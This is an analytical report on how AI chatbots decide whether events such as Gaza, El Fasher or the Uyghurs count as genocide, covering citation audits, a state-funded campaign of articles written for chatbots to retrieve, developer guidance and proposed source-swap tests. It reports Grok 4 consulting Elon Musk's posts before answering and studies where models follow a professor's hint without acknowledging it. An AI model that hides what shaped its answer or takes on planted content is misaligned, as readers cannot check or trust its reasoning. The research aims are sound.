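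These percentages count answers that cite at least one such outlet, so they don't show how much of an answer depended on it. The Global Times is a poor source on whether China is committing genocide against the Uyghurs, but a good one on what the Chinese authorities want people to believe. An answer that cites and labels it as a source for China's denial is better than one that omits the denial. Bloomberg's report doesn't separate citations for China's position from citations for what happened, and it gives no figure for questions about genocide.

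Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. An automated grader can assess thousands of answers consistently, but it can also repeat the same mistake throughout. The company's chief executive, Campbell Brown, formerly Meta's head of news partnerships, says that AI developers are "grading their own homework". Her company has a commercial interest in that complaint, and outsiders need to be able to check its grading too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

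Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If that holds for questions about genocide, a reader who sees the ICJ and two UN bodies in the footnotes has more reason to open the links.

### The claim about Al Jazeera

*'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News*, an article in the Washington Free Beacon, claims that the Qatar-funded news network is one of the two top sources on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for ChatGPT, Gemini and the search-based chatbot Perplexity. The Free Beacon is a conservative American news site that strongly supports Israel.

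Most of its evidence is what the chatbots wrote when its reporters asked them about their sources. ChatGPT replied that over the past month it had drawn on Al Jazeera and Reuters "very frequently", on the Associated Press and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz frequently, and on the New York Times and the Times of Israel occasionally. But a chatbot doesn't normally have a record of the links it has shown to millions of users. It can produce a plausible ranking without one, just as Grok produced several explanations of its own suspension. The reporters could have tested the claim by asking many questions about the conflict and counting the links.

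The article has better evidence that chatbots describe outlets unevenly. Gemini listed +972 Magazine and Mondoweiss, both very critical of Israel, among its reliable sources, but excluded explicitly pro-Israel organisations on the grounds that they do advocacy. It also called the first two "primarily advocacy journalism outlets", so it should have excluded them as well if advocacy is a reason to leave a source out.

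The Free Beacon suggests that this reliance may be why chatbots answer as they do about genocide, but the ChatGPT answer it quotes only weakly supports this. The answer described the evidence of genocide as strong and growing, but added that no binding court had conclusively decided the question. It referred to "credible reports" without attributing them. ChatGPT may have found them in Al Jazeera, but Al Jazeera, Reuters and Haaretz all report what the UN and human rights organisations publish, so replacing one outlet with another could leave the same authorities in the answer.

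### Articles written for chatbots to find

In August 2026 the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a new think tank, posted more than 100 articles about Israel and the Palestinians within a week. Their titles resemble questions people type into a chatbot, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?" and "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" None of the articles has a named author, and the website lists no researchers, according to Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026). Novara is a left-wing British outlet that refers to the war as genocide, and its article relies partly on earlier reporting by Politico.

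The evidence that Israel paid for this is strong. An American advertising agency, Piro, created the institute as part of its work for Havas Media, a French company that handles most of Israel's foreign influence work in the United States. Public US filings describe the articles as part of a $100,000 campaign to "educate the US public regarding Israel". Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg confirmed to Politico that the Israeli state had hired his agency. Havas and the institute didn't respond.

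Rosenberg did not deny the connection. He said the work was meant to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation, while Novara calls the articles sanitised publicity. An article can be both accurate and one-sided, so a reader would have to check each one. The aim of reaching chatbots is partly inferred from the titles, but the inference is fairly safe because Piro also tested whether chatbots were using the articles.

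Three sets of tests gave different results:

- Piro found that ChatGPT and other models drew on the articles when answering questions about Gaza, the Israeli army, anti-Zionism and antisemitism.
- Novara asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions, and none of them used the institute as a source.
- The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on it when asked, "Is the IDF the most moral army?"

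Piro had a reason to report success to its client. The Jerusalem Post's result is easier to explain, because the institute had published an article called "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" A search system is very likely to find a page whose title nearly repeats the question, especially if few other pages do. Many more established pages address "Is Israel committing genocide?", so the result doesn't apply to that question.

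As Novara describes them, all three tests checked whether chatbots used the articles as a source, and none measured whether a chatbot's verdict changed. The article on starvation is the most likely to matter for genocide, since deliberately starving a group can be one of the Convention's five acts. A model that cited it as research by "the Hanover Institute for Public Policy" would present an accused state's case as the work of an apparently independent body. RT and the Global Times also publish for governments, but their government ties are well known, and a model can easily label them.

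Other efforts are harder to assess. Tech for Palestine has a diagram of groups that it believes are trying to influence what AI learns, and it lists a firm called Clock Tower X as targeting AI through web content. According to its note, some of the diagram's lines show plans, or effects that were intended or inferred, so the diagram isn't evidence that the firm changed any answer.

### When one new page changed an answer

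A single page can change what chatbots say, at least about minor news. From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put neutrally worded questions about false claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before it published an article on each claim, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, none described as being about genocide.

Most of the models at first accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but those that did all corrected the mistake after the fact check appeared. With a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct themselves, but two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong answer. Grok also dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, after a fact check, but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't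 the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method, which reached the models through interfaces meant for software developers. Google said its current website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Other outlets may also have published corrections between the two rounds of questions. But several models cited the new article for their new answers, and in those cases the article is the most likely reason the answer changed.

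Few pages had discussed the fake Ryanair picture before Full Fact did, so one good article could supply most of what a search found. Thousands of articles already discuss Gaza, and models have been trained on many of them. A new page would probably have more influence on answers about a massacre that has just happened, or one that few people have written about in the user's language. The first publisher may then supply both the verdict and the authority that the model cites for it.

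## How do models answer when the authorities disagree?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each publish some of the rules they write for their models. These include passages on evidence, experts or contested topics, but none ranks courts, UN inquiries, scholars and governments against one another as authorities on genocide. A model's ranking must therefore come from somewhere else, such as its training, the pages it retrieves or how it interprets a general instruction to be balanced.

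### What the developers have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should usually describe the range of views without taking a side. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, so if a user asks "Is genocide justified?", the model should clearly answer that it is wrong.

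That example is little help with the question "Was this genocide?", which is partly about facts and partly about how to apply a legal definition. A model that treats the question as factual should give the best-supported answer. A model that treats it as a topic with several perspectives should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance and evidence can differ. The historical evidence for the Armenian genocide is very strong, yet only about a sixth of the world's states recognise it.

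In another Model Spec example, OpenAI wants its models to describe the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a massacre and to mention that China censors the subject, so it evidently doesn't expect them to wait for a government to agree. In a separate example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the model flips an imaginary coin and answers "YES". If a model did the same when asked about genocide, its verdict would be based on no evidence.

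That version dates from October 2025, and OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the guidance on objectivity, but the August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification might help when a user writes that the ICJ found genocide in Gaza "plausible", a premise ChatGPT accepted in 2024.

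Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* comes closest to a rule about when to defer to authorities. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. The document calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a model that talks to so many people could shift public opinion more than any individual.

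Anthropic's more specific guidance tends to favour attribution. In its published work on political even-handedness, Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the instructions that precede conversations in Anthropic's own apps, lets Claude withhold its opinions on "currently contested political topics" and summarise the existing positions. Claude can also decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue.

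None of this guidance explains when a question stops being contested, such as whether a court ruling is enough to settle it or one government's denial is enough to keep it open. Claude could reasonably cite Anthropic's wording to treat the Armenian genocide either as settled, because historians broadly agree, or as contested, because Turkey objects.

According to the same instructions, Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge is reliable up to the end of June 2026. Claude should neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't check. Without a web search, it should therefore not confirm that the ICJ ruled against Myanmar in November 2026, and any account it gave of the authorities would omit the most important recent judgment.

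Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* suggests that Gemini use "authoritative sources" for informational questions and present several viewpoints in a balanced way on potentially divisive ones, unless the user asks for a particular perspective. It doesn't define "authoritative" or explain how Gemini should recognise a divisive topic. In one of its examples, a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, and Gemini should explain why the claim is false, then mention some popular arguments for it as context. An answer on the Armenian genocide could follow the same order, giving the verdict first and then Turkey's position. Google also warns in its policy guidelines that Gemini's answers may reflect "limited viewpoints".

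xAI's instructions for Grok are more openly suspicious of established sources. In May 2025 they warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). In July, a new version told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if evidence supports them. An unofficial copy from later that month, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), adds that on controversial questions Grok should look for sources representing "all parties". In the case of El Fasher, the parties include the RSF, which is accused of the killings. An accused party's denial belongs in a full answer, but it isn't an independent investigation.

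The change in July fits Grok's claim that an update that month had made it blunter about Gaza, but it doesn't show that the update caused any particular answer. xAI may have rewritten the instructions since, and the published text may also be incomplete. When xAI explained why Grok had posted antisemitic material that July, it quoted a line from the instructions that was missing from the published history, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out.

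All these documents are better evidence of what developers want than of what their models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. It has also tested models for political even-handedness, and Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and has an interest in the result, though its own model didn't score highest. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model relies on the right authority, because a model could treat political opponents alike and still give a government's denial as much weight as decades of research.

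### Six possible rules

A developer that wanted to fill this gap could choose from at least six simple rules:

1. International courts only: call an event genocide if the ICJ or an international criminal tribunal has ruled that genocide took place.
2. Any court: accept rulings by national courts as well.
3. A UN inquiry: accept the conclusion of a commission of inquiry, fact-finding mission or similar panel of investigators.
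4. A government determination: accept a formal statement by a government or parliament.
5. A scholars' association: accept a resolution that its members have passed.
6. The Convention applied independently: take the facts from courts, investigators and historians, then work out whether the acts and the intent meet the legal definition, whatever anyone else has called the event.

The table shows the result of applying each rule alone, as of December 2026. "No ruling" means the rule gives no answer, not that the event wasn't genocide.

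| Event | International courts only | Any court | UN inquiry | Government determination | Scholars' association | Convention applied independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | No ruling | Yes | No inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Armenian genocide | No ruling | Yes | No inquiry | Yes; Turkey denies it | Yes | Yes |
| Srebrenica | Yes | Yes | No inquiry | Yes | No known vote | Yes |
| Khmer victims in Cambodia | No ruling | Yes | No position | Unclear | No known vote | Probably not |
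| Rohingya, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Genocidal intent inferred | Yes | Yes | Yes, but intent is disputed |
| Uyghurs | No ruling | No ruling | No inquiry | Yes; China denies it | No known vote | Uncertain |
| Gaza | No ruling | No ruling | Yes | Yes; Israel denies it | Yes | Uncertain |
| El Fasher | No ruling | No known ruling | Genocidal intent inferred | Unclear | No known vote | Probably |

Several of the entries depend on how strictly the rule is read. The Holocaust has a yes under national courts because Israel convicted Adolf Eichmann of an offence modelled on the Convention's definition. Its yes under scholars doesn't depend on any particular vote, because scholars in the field compare other cases with it. The national court entry for the Armenians rests on a 2011 ruling in Argentina, where a federal judge, Norberto Oyarbide, declared that the Turkish state had committed genocide. The case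 was meant to establish the truth and could not punish anyone.

The ruling that Khmers were victims of genocide comes from a tribunal that Cambodia's new, Vietnamese-backed government set up in Phnom Penh in 1979. It convicted Pol Pot and his foreign minister, Ieng Sary, in their absence, using its own definition of genocide, which was much broader than the Genocide Convention's. Twenty years later, a UN group of experts reported that the Khmer Rouge's treatment of several minorities appeared to meet the Convention's definition, but took no position on whether the killing of Khmers did. Governments often refer to "the Cambodian genocide" without specifying the victims. Britain's recognition followed court decisions, and the 2018 genocide convictions covered only crimes against the Vietnamese and the Cham.

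The "yes" for Gaza under the government rule relies on South Africa's accusation at the ICJ, which a stricter reader might not count as a formal determination. The entry for El Fasher is unclear because the United States made its determination on the RSF before the group captured the city.

A model should also check what kind of body an institution is before applying any of these rules. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal in London concluded that China had committed genocide by preventing births. Despite its name, it was a private panel with no legal powers, so it doesn't count as a court.

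The entries in the last column are judgments, and the difficult ones mostly depend on intent. It is hard to argue that the Khmer Rouge targeted the Khmers as such, and coerced birth control in Xinjiang may have been meant to control the Uyghur population rather than destroy it. For Gaza, the main difficulty is what to infer about intent from deaths in combat and from restrictions on food and water. The evidence on El Fasher is stronger because the RSF reportedly killed people who were trying to leave, and an army that only wanted to drive them out would have had little reason to do that.

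### Where the rules split

No event gets a plain yes under all six rules. Violence against the Rohingya comes closest, but until 19 November 2026 neither court rule would have given an answer for it.

Governments are the only authorities in the table that have formally denied that any of these events was genocide. Courts, inquiries and scholars' associations have called an event genocide, inferred intent or reached no decision. Most of the disagreement in the table is therefore between an authority that called an event genocide and one that has not decided. When a model answers that "experts are divided" on such a case, some of those experts may be bodies that never considered the question.

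Each of the rules that rely on an authority also has consequences that almost nobody would accept:

- A model that followed only international courts could not call the Holocaust genocide. A developer could add an exception because the evidence is overwhelming, but the model would then be relying on evidence for the most important case in the table.
- A model that accepted any court would have to accept the 1979 tribunal, where even a defence lawyer denounced the absent defendants. It would also have to accept courts controlled by a government that wanted to accuse an enemy.
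- A model that accepted only UN inquiries would have no answer on the Holocaust or on Srebrenica.
- A model that accepted any government's determination would have had to agree with Russia in 2022 that Ukraine was committing genocide. It would also have no way to choose when governments contradict each other.
- A model that followed the scholars' association could base an answer to millions of people on fewer than a hundred members' votes.

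Applying the Convention independently doesn't produce an equally absurd result for any of these eight events. But the answer then depends entirely on the model's judgment, which may be unreliable or biased. In the Poli-Bias study, for instance, Mistral-Small-3.2 mentioned genocide in only one of two matching scenarios. A model also can't question witnesses, and it may miss evidence that a court would have obtained from the accused state.

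Combining the rules works better than choosing one. If an international court has considered the full evidence on the same victims, place and period, a model has good reason to follow it on the legal question. Otherwise the model could apply the Convention to what investigators found, and use governments' and associations' statements mainly to find evidence it has overlooked. The model would still answer yes for the Holocaust, the Armenians, Srebrenica and the Rohingya, and leave Gaza and the Uyghurs open. People who give UN commissions more weight will object to the result on Gaza, and those who give governments more weight will object to the result on the Uyghurs, but only if they know which ranking the model used.

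### Three ways of answering

The most direct answer a model can give is a verdict, which is right for the Holocaust or Srebrenica because a list of competing views would make a settled question look open. But a verdict can convey false certainty. If a model answers "yes" about both Srebrenica and Gaza, a reader can't tell that two courts have ruled on Srebrenica and that a case about Gaza is still pending. An unexplained "no" is at least as misleading, especially if the model's only reason is that no court has ruled.

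A model can also attribute each view to whoever holds it. This works well when the evidence is incomplete, or when users want to know what each body has concluded. Users can then decide whom to trust, and any bias in the model's own judgment does less harm. Google's guidance on divisive topics and Anthropic's on contested political topics both point toward this approach.

The main danger of attribution is false balance. A list that gives one sentence to an investigation and one to the accused party's denial can make them seem equally credible. Many of Grok-3-mini's inaccurate texts about disputed history had a similar fault. OpenAI's advice to give attention in proportion to evidence would help, but a model that follows it has to judge which evidence is stronger, which goes beyond reporting what others say.

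A model can also answer "Probably, because...", which gives the reader a verdict, the main reasons for it and an idea of how easily it might change. This seems the best fit for Anthropic's wish that Claude be neither vague nor overconfident. ChatGPT's answer on Gaza in the Free Beacon partly did this, since it covered both the strength of the evidence and the lack of a court ruling. But it didn't identify the reports it relied on, so a reader couldn't check who had written them.

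That omission illustrates the main failure here, which is that the reader can't see how the model ranked the authorities. To get from conflicting findings to "probably", a model has to give one body more weight than another. If it doesn't name that body and explain the choice, the reader can't challenge it. A bare verdict also hides the ranking, but it doesn't look like an explanation.

A model's hidden ranking of authorities can include less expected sources than courts or scholars. In July 2025, Willison (2025) reported that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial question, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. One of its searches was for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. After such a search, Grok might cite the ICJ and the UN, and a reader who saw only the answer wouldn't know that Musk's opinion might have influenced it.

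Companies that build products on a model can also hide a ranking of authorities. OpenAI generally lets them set the model's viewpoint, and acknowledges that users may not know they have done so. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

### El Fasher answered in each way

Suppose a user asks in December 2026, "Did the RSF commit genocide in El Fasher?" The answers below are constructed illustrations.

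A verdict alone:

> "Yes. The RSF committed genocide in El Fasher in 2025, when its fighters singled out and killed Zaghawa and Fur civilians."

Attribution:

> "A UN fact-finding mission reported 'indications pointing to genocide'. The UN human rights office reported war crimes and possible crimes against humanity, and Amnesty International found crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. The RSF denies such abuses. No international court has ruled on the question."

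A verdict with its basis and strength:

> "Probably, though no international court has ruled on it. A UN mission interviewed 320 victims and witnesses and concluded that an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur was the only reasonable explanation for the RSF's conduct. Its report deserves the most weight because it tested the evidence against each part of the legal definition. But the RSF did not answer its questions, and captors often released prisoners for ransom, which could suggest another motive. Amnesty International also investigated and reported crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, but not genocide."

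The bare verdict may well be right, and it identifies the perpetrators and the victims. But it is more definite than the mission's formal conclusion, and it doesn't mention that no court has ruled. Someone who later read Amnesty's report could reasonably feel misled.

Every sentence in the attributed answer is accurate, but many readers would conclude from it that one investigation had found genocide and two had rejected it. The model could prevent this by adding, "Neither the human rights office nor Amnesty ruled out genocide." The answer also leaves out that the mission examined the legal definition point by point.

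The answer that starts with "probably" is the most useful of the three for someone deciding what to believe. It names the body it relies on most and gives a reason, so a reader who considers UN missions unreliable knows what to discount. It is also the longest, and "probably" is a judgment rather than a measurement from any source. A more cautious model could write "quite possibly" based on the same evidence, and that wording would be just as defensible.

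The attributed answer would be better if the user had asked what investigators had concluded, as long as it included the correction about Amnesty and the human rights office. It is also safer for a model that can't search the web. The mission published a second report in July 2026, after Claude Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends. A model that hasn't seen that report can still accurately state, with dates, what the mission concluded in February.

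## How can one test which authority decides a model's answer?

A source-swap test can show which authority decides a model's answer because it changes only what an authority concluded. Researchers have run similar experiments with invented facts, news articles and hotels, and others could apply the method to genocide.

### Why counting citations is not enough

A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can answer "Berlin" and then cite any retrieved page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped cause the model to make it. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful because the model had fitted them to an answer it already had.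 The experiment tested one model with altered documents, so this isn't an estimate for current chatbots. But a model's citation of the ICJ on Srebrenica could be unfaithful in the same way.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what causes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model anyone can download, to cite a document. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones controlled the citation. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The internal values at the point where the model produced its answer mattered less than expected. If larger models work similarly, a model might cite a UN report on the Rohingya mainly because the report mentions the Rohingya.

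A cited page can contradict the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. On questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its own web search, it answered without opening any page 53.6% of the time. A model could similarly retrieve a report of the Myanmar judgment, answer that no court has ruled, and cite the report.

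Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but that text isn't a reliable record either. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, its reasoning contained words related to the hint but its answer did not. Models mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, the highest rate for any hint. If the same pattern holds for questions about genocide, counting citations will overstate the influence of respectable authorities compared with influences that models mention less often.

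Young detected these mentions by searching for keywords such as "expert", but a model can use such words without the professor having influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only in a final check of its answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which used AI judges on the same set of experiments, found that models acknowledged the professor's influence only 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate among six kinds of hint. How open models appear to be about following an authority therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

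### Which sources win when facts conflict

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the source of a claim affects which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. The researchers gave 13 downloadable models two tables about an invented person, place, product or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then credited each one to a different invented source. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

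They measured a source's effect by subtraction:

source preference = probability of an answer with sources shown − probability of the same answer without sources

As a hypothetical example, a model might give one birth date a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when a government agency gives that date and a social media user gives another. Its preference for the agency would then be 12 percentage points. The people and sources in the actual test were invented, so the models could not have learned the right answer in training.

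Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both types of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The order stayed mostly the same when "Can't be answered" was an option. Most models rarely chose that option, although they had too little information to resolve the conflict.

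Repetition reversed the order. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against two social media users in three ways:

- Two users each had their own table with the same detail. All the models switched to the users' version, and the average preference moved by about 34 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. The models switched again, with an average movement of about 30 points, although there was no new source.
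- Two users shared a single table. The models kept their preference for the government, and the average movement was only about 6 points.

Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than adding a second source. Instructing models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training of one small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

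*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) also reports that models accept false claims more often when several outlets appear to repeat them. Three models accepted 6% or 7% of false statements about known facts when each statement was shown alone. They accepted 16% to 31% after seeing three identical reports credited to different outlets, and 25% to 51% after seeing three differently worded reports. Such repetition is a serious risk for questions about genocide, because many news sites and campaign groups repeat the same UN report or scholars' resolution.

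The government sources in *Whose Facts Win?* were bodies such as a civil registry, which is a natural authority on dates of birth. The paper's result therefore doesn't show that a model would trust a foreign ministry over a newspaper on genocide, let alone over a court.

### What happened when researchers swapped news sources

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers on articles from real news outlets. The articles covered 3,855 events and came from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, a model read three articles and chose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one condition, showed them in another, and in a third showed them with an instruction not to favour any outlet. In three further conditions, they swapped the names between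 articles.

Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models showed weaker preferences. Telling the models not to be biased was largely ineffective and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

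More specific instructions worked better in a separate task. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. A developer who wants a model to follow courts might therefore have more success telling it to do so than asking it to be neutral, but this would need testing.

The models' preferences also depended on the topic. They chose papers credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. A ranking of authorities on birth dates or news may therefore not apply to genocide.

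*Whose Facts Win?* and *In Agents We Trust* make it likely that the name attached to a finding can change a model's answer. Neither paper tests genocide verdicts or shows how models rank courts, UN inquiries, scholars and governments.

### An audit of answers about real events

An audit of real events can measure which verdicts models give and which authorities they name. It could work like this:

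1. Choose events on which the authorities differ, such as Gaza, El Fasher and the treatment of the Uyghurs. Add Srebrenica, on which the courts agree, and the 1991–1995 war in Croatia, where the ICJ rejected both sides' claims. Nine events would be a manageable number.
2. Write four questions about each event. An open question such as "What happened to the Rohingya in 2017?" shows whether the model brings up genocide by itself. A direct question asks whether it was genocide. The other two lead the model towards yes ("Why was this genocide?") and towards no ("Why do people wrongly call this genocide?"). None of them should name an authority.
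3. Ask in English, in a language of the victims and in a language of the accused. Makhortykh and colleagues used three languages for a similar reason. Native speakers should check that the word for genocide has the same force in each.
4. Ask with web search switched off, then on. Record which pages the model found and which it opened.
5. Ask each question 20 times in a fresh conversation, because answers vary by chance. If ten of 20 answers are yes, the margin of error is still about 22 percentage points either way.
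6. Have two people code each answer independently, without knowing which wording or search setting produced it.

That makes up to 9 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 20 = 4,320 answers for each model. The model should answer in its own words, because a rigid format can make it look more careful than it is in ordinary use. In a check by Walters and colleagues, requiring a fixed answer line lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 points.

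Suppose the question is "Has the RSF committed genocide in Darfur?" and the model replies, "Yes. A UN mission inferred genocidal intent, so the RSF has committed genocide throughout Darfur since 2023." The coders would fill in four fields for this constructed answer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes |
| Authority named | UN fact-finding mission on Sudan |
| Accuracy of the description | Correct: the mission inferred genocidal intent |
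| Scope | Too wide: the finding concerns the Zaghawa and Fur in El Fasher |

Recording accuracy and scope separately is useful because a model can report a finding correctly and still apply it to the wrong victims, place or period. Verdicts need at least three codes (yes, no and undecided), and coders should also record when an answer only attributes views to others.

The Rohingya case offers a partial test of whether an authority's conclusion causes a model's answer. If a model trained before 19 November 2026 answers "undecided" without search and "yes" with it, the new judgment is a likely reason. But the pages it found will also contain journalists' wording and evidence from UN investigators, which could also explain the change. For most real events, researchers can't change what an authority concluded, so they need an invented event.

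### A source-swap test with an invented event

The description of the event should leave the question of intent open, because an authority can't change a verdict that the facts have already settled. For example:

> "In 2051 the army of Orvane killed about 9,000 Teshi villagers in Lower Sarn province and drove 60,000 others across the border. Some officers told their men to 'leave no Teshi behind'. The army was fighting a Teshi armed group, and its written orders described the operation as counterinsurgency."

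Four sentences follow, one each for an international court, a UN inquiry, an association of genocide scholars and the government of a distant state. Each sentence has one of three endings:

- "has concluded that this was genocide" (yes)
- "has concluded that this was not genocide" (no)
- "has not considered whether this was genocide" (silent)

Four authorities, each with three possible positions, make 81 combinations. The researcher gives the model every combination 20 times and asks, "Was this genocide?", which produces 1,620 answers. The facts never change, and all four authorities refer to the same victims, place and period.

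The order of the four sentences should be random. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, found that moving a hotel to the top of a list made models more likely to recommend it, by about as much as a price cut of $12 a night. If one court always came first, it could seem more influential than it was.

Extra versions would help to interpret the results. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) compares objections from a labelled expert with the same objections from an anonymous source. The researcher could similarly replace "an international court" with "a body" to separate the effect of a finding from the effect of the court's name. Two more versions could repeat one authority's conclusion in three news reports, one with a note that all three reprint the same story and one without. The wording of the silent ending could also vary, since "the case is pending"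 and "the court has no jurisdiction" might have different effects.

### Calculating each authority's weight

The test needs to measure what researchers who study choices call the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. Baig and colleagues measured it in 12 models and found that a top guest rating made a hotel 31.6 percentage points more likely to be recommended. In the genocide test, the attributes are the authorities' positions and the outcome is a verdict of genocide.

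The remaining numbers in this calculation are invented. Each authority takes each position in 27 of the 81 combinations, or 540 answers. The table gives the percentage of those answers in which the model called the event genocide.

| Authority | Authority says yes | Authority is silent | Authority says no | Weight (yes minus no) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 74% | 51% | 22% | 52 points | ±5 |
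| UN inquiry | 58% | 50% | 39% | 19 points | ±6 |
| Scholars | 51% | 49% | 47% | 4 points | ±6 |
| Government | 50% | 49% | 48% | 2 points | ±6 |

The court's weight is 74 − 22 = 52 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two percentages is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers behind them. For the court:

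1.96 × √[(0.74 × 0.26)/540 + (0.22 × 0.78)/540] ≈ 0.05, or 5 points

The court's weight is therefore probably between 47 and 57 points, and clearly larger than the UN inquiry's. The weights of the scholars and the government are smaller than their margins, so this test can't show that either has any effect. Cutting their margins from 6 points to 2 would take nine times as many answers, or 14,580.

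The column for silence tests whether the model treats a missing ruling as a denial. If it did, the figure in that column would be close to the 22% for a court that says no. In this example it is 51%, so the model distinguishes the two.

An average can hide how the authorities interact. Suppose the UN inquiry's weight is 41 points when the court has not ruled, 8 points when the court has said yes, and 8 points when it has said no. These weights average to the 19 points in the table, but the model follows the court if it has ruled and otherwise relies on the UN inquiry. For Gaza, where no court has decided, the relevant weight would be 41 points. Each of the three weights has a wider margin of error than the average, about 9 points, because it is based on fewer answers.

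The effect of a source can also depend on what it says. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that changing the source of an argument altered models' ratings in ways that depended on the argument, so a fixed bonus for each source could not explain the results. One proposed explanation is that the effect depends on whether people would expect that source to make that argument. A government that accuses its ally of genocide might therefore carry more weight than one that accuses its enemy. A researcher could test this by adding the alliance to the description of the source.

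One invented event is also too few. Suppose the researcher repeats the test with ten events, and the court's weight averages 48 points with a standard deviation of 12 between events. The margin is then 2.26 × 12/√10, or about 9 points, where 2.26 replaces 1.96 because there are only ten events. This margin is wider than before, despite ten times as many answers, because it includes differences between events. Abboud and colleagues likewise calculated their margins by resampling scenarios, since answers about the same scenario are not independent.

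One can then compare each authority's weight with how often the model cites it. Suppose the model named the scholars in 60% of its answers and the court in 55%. A count of citations would put the scholars first, although changing their conclusion moved the verdict by only 4 points. Baig and colleagues found a milder mismatch when models chose hotels. The models' stated reasons broadly matched what affected their choices, but the models often cited a hotel's brand, which had little effect, and left out its position in the list, which had more.

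### What these tests cannot settle

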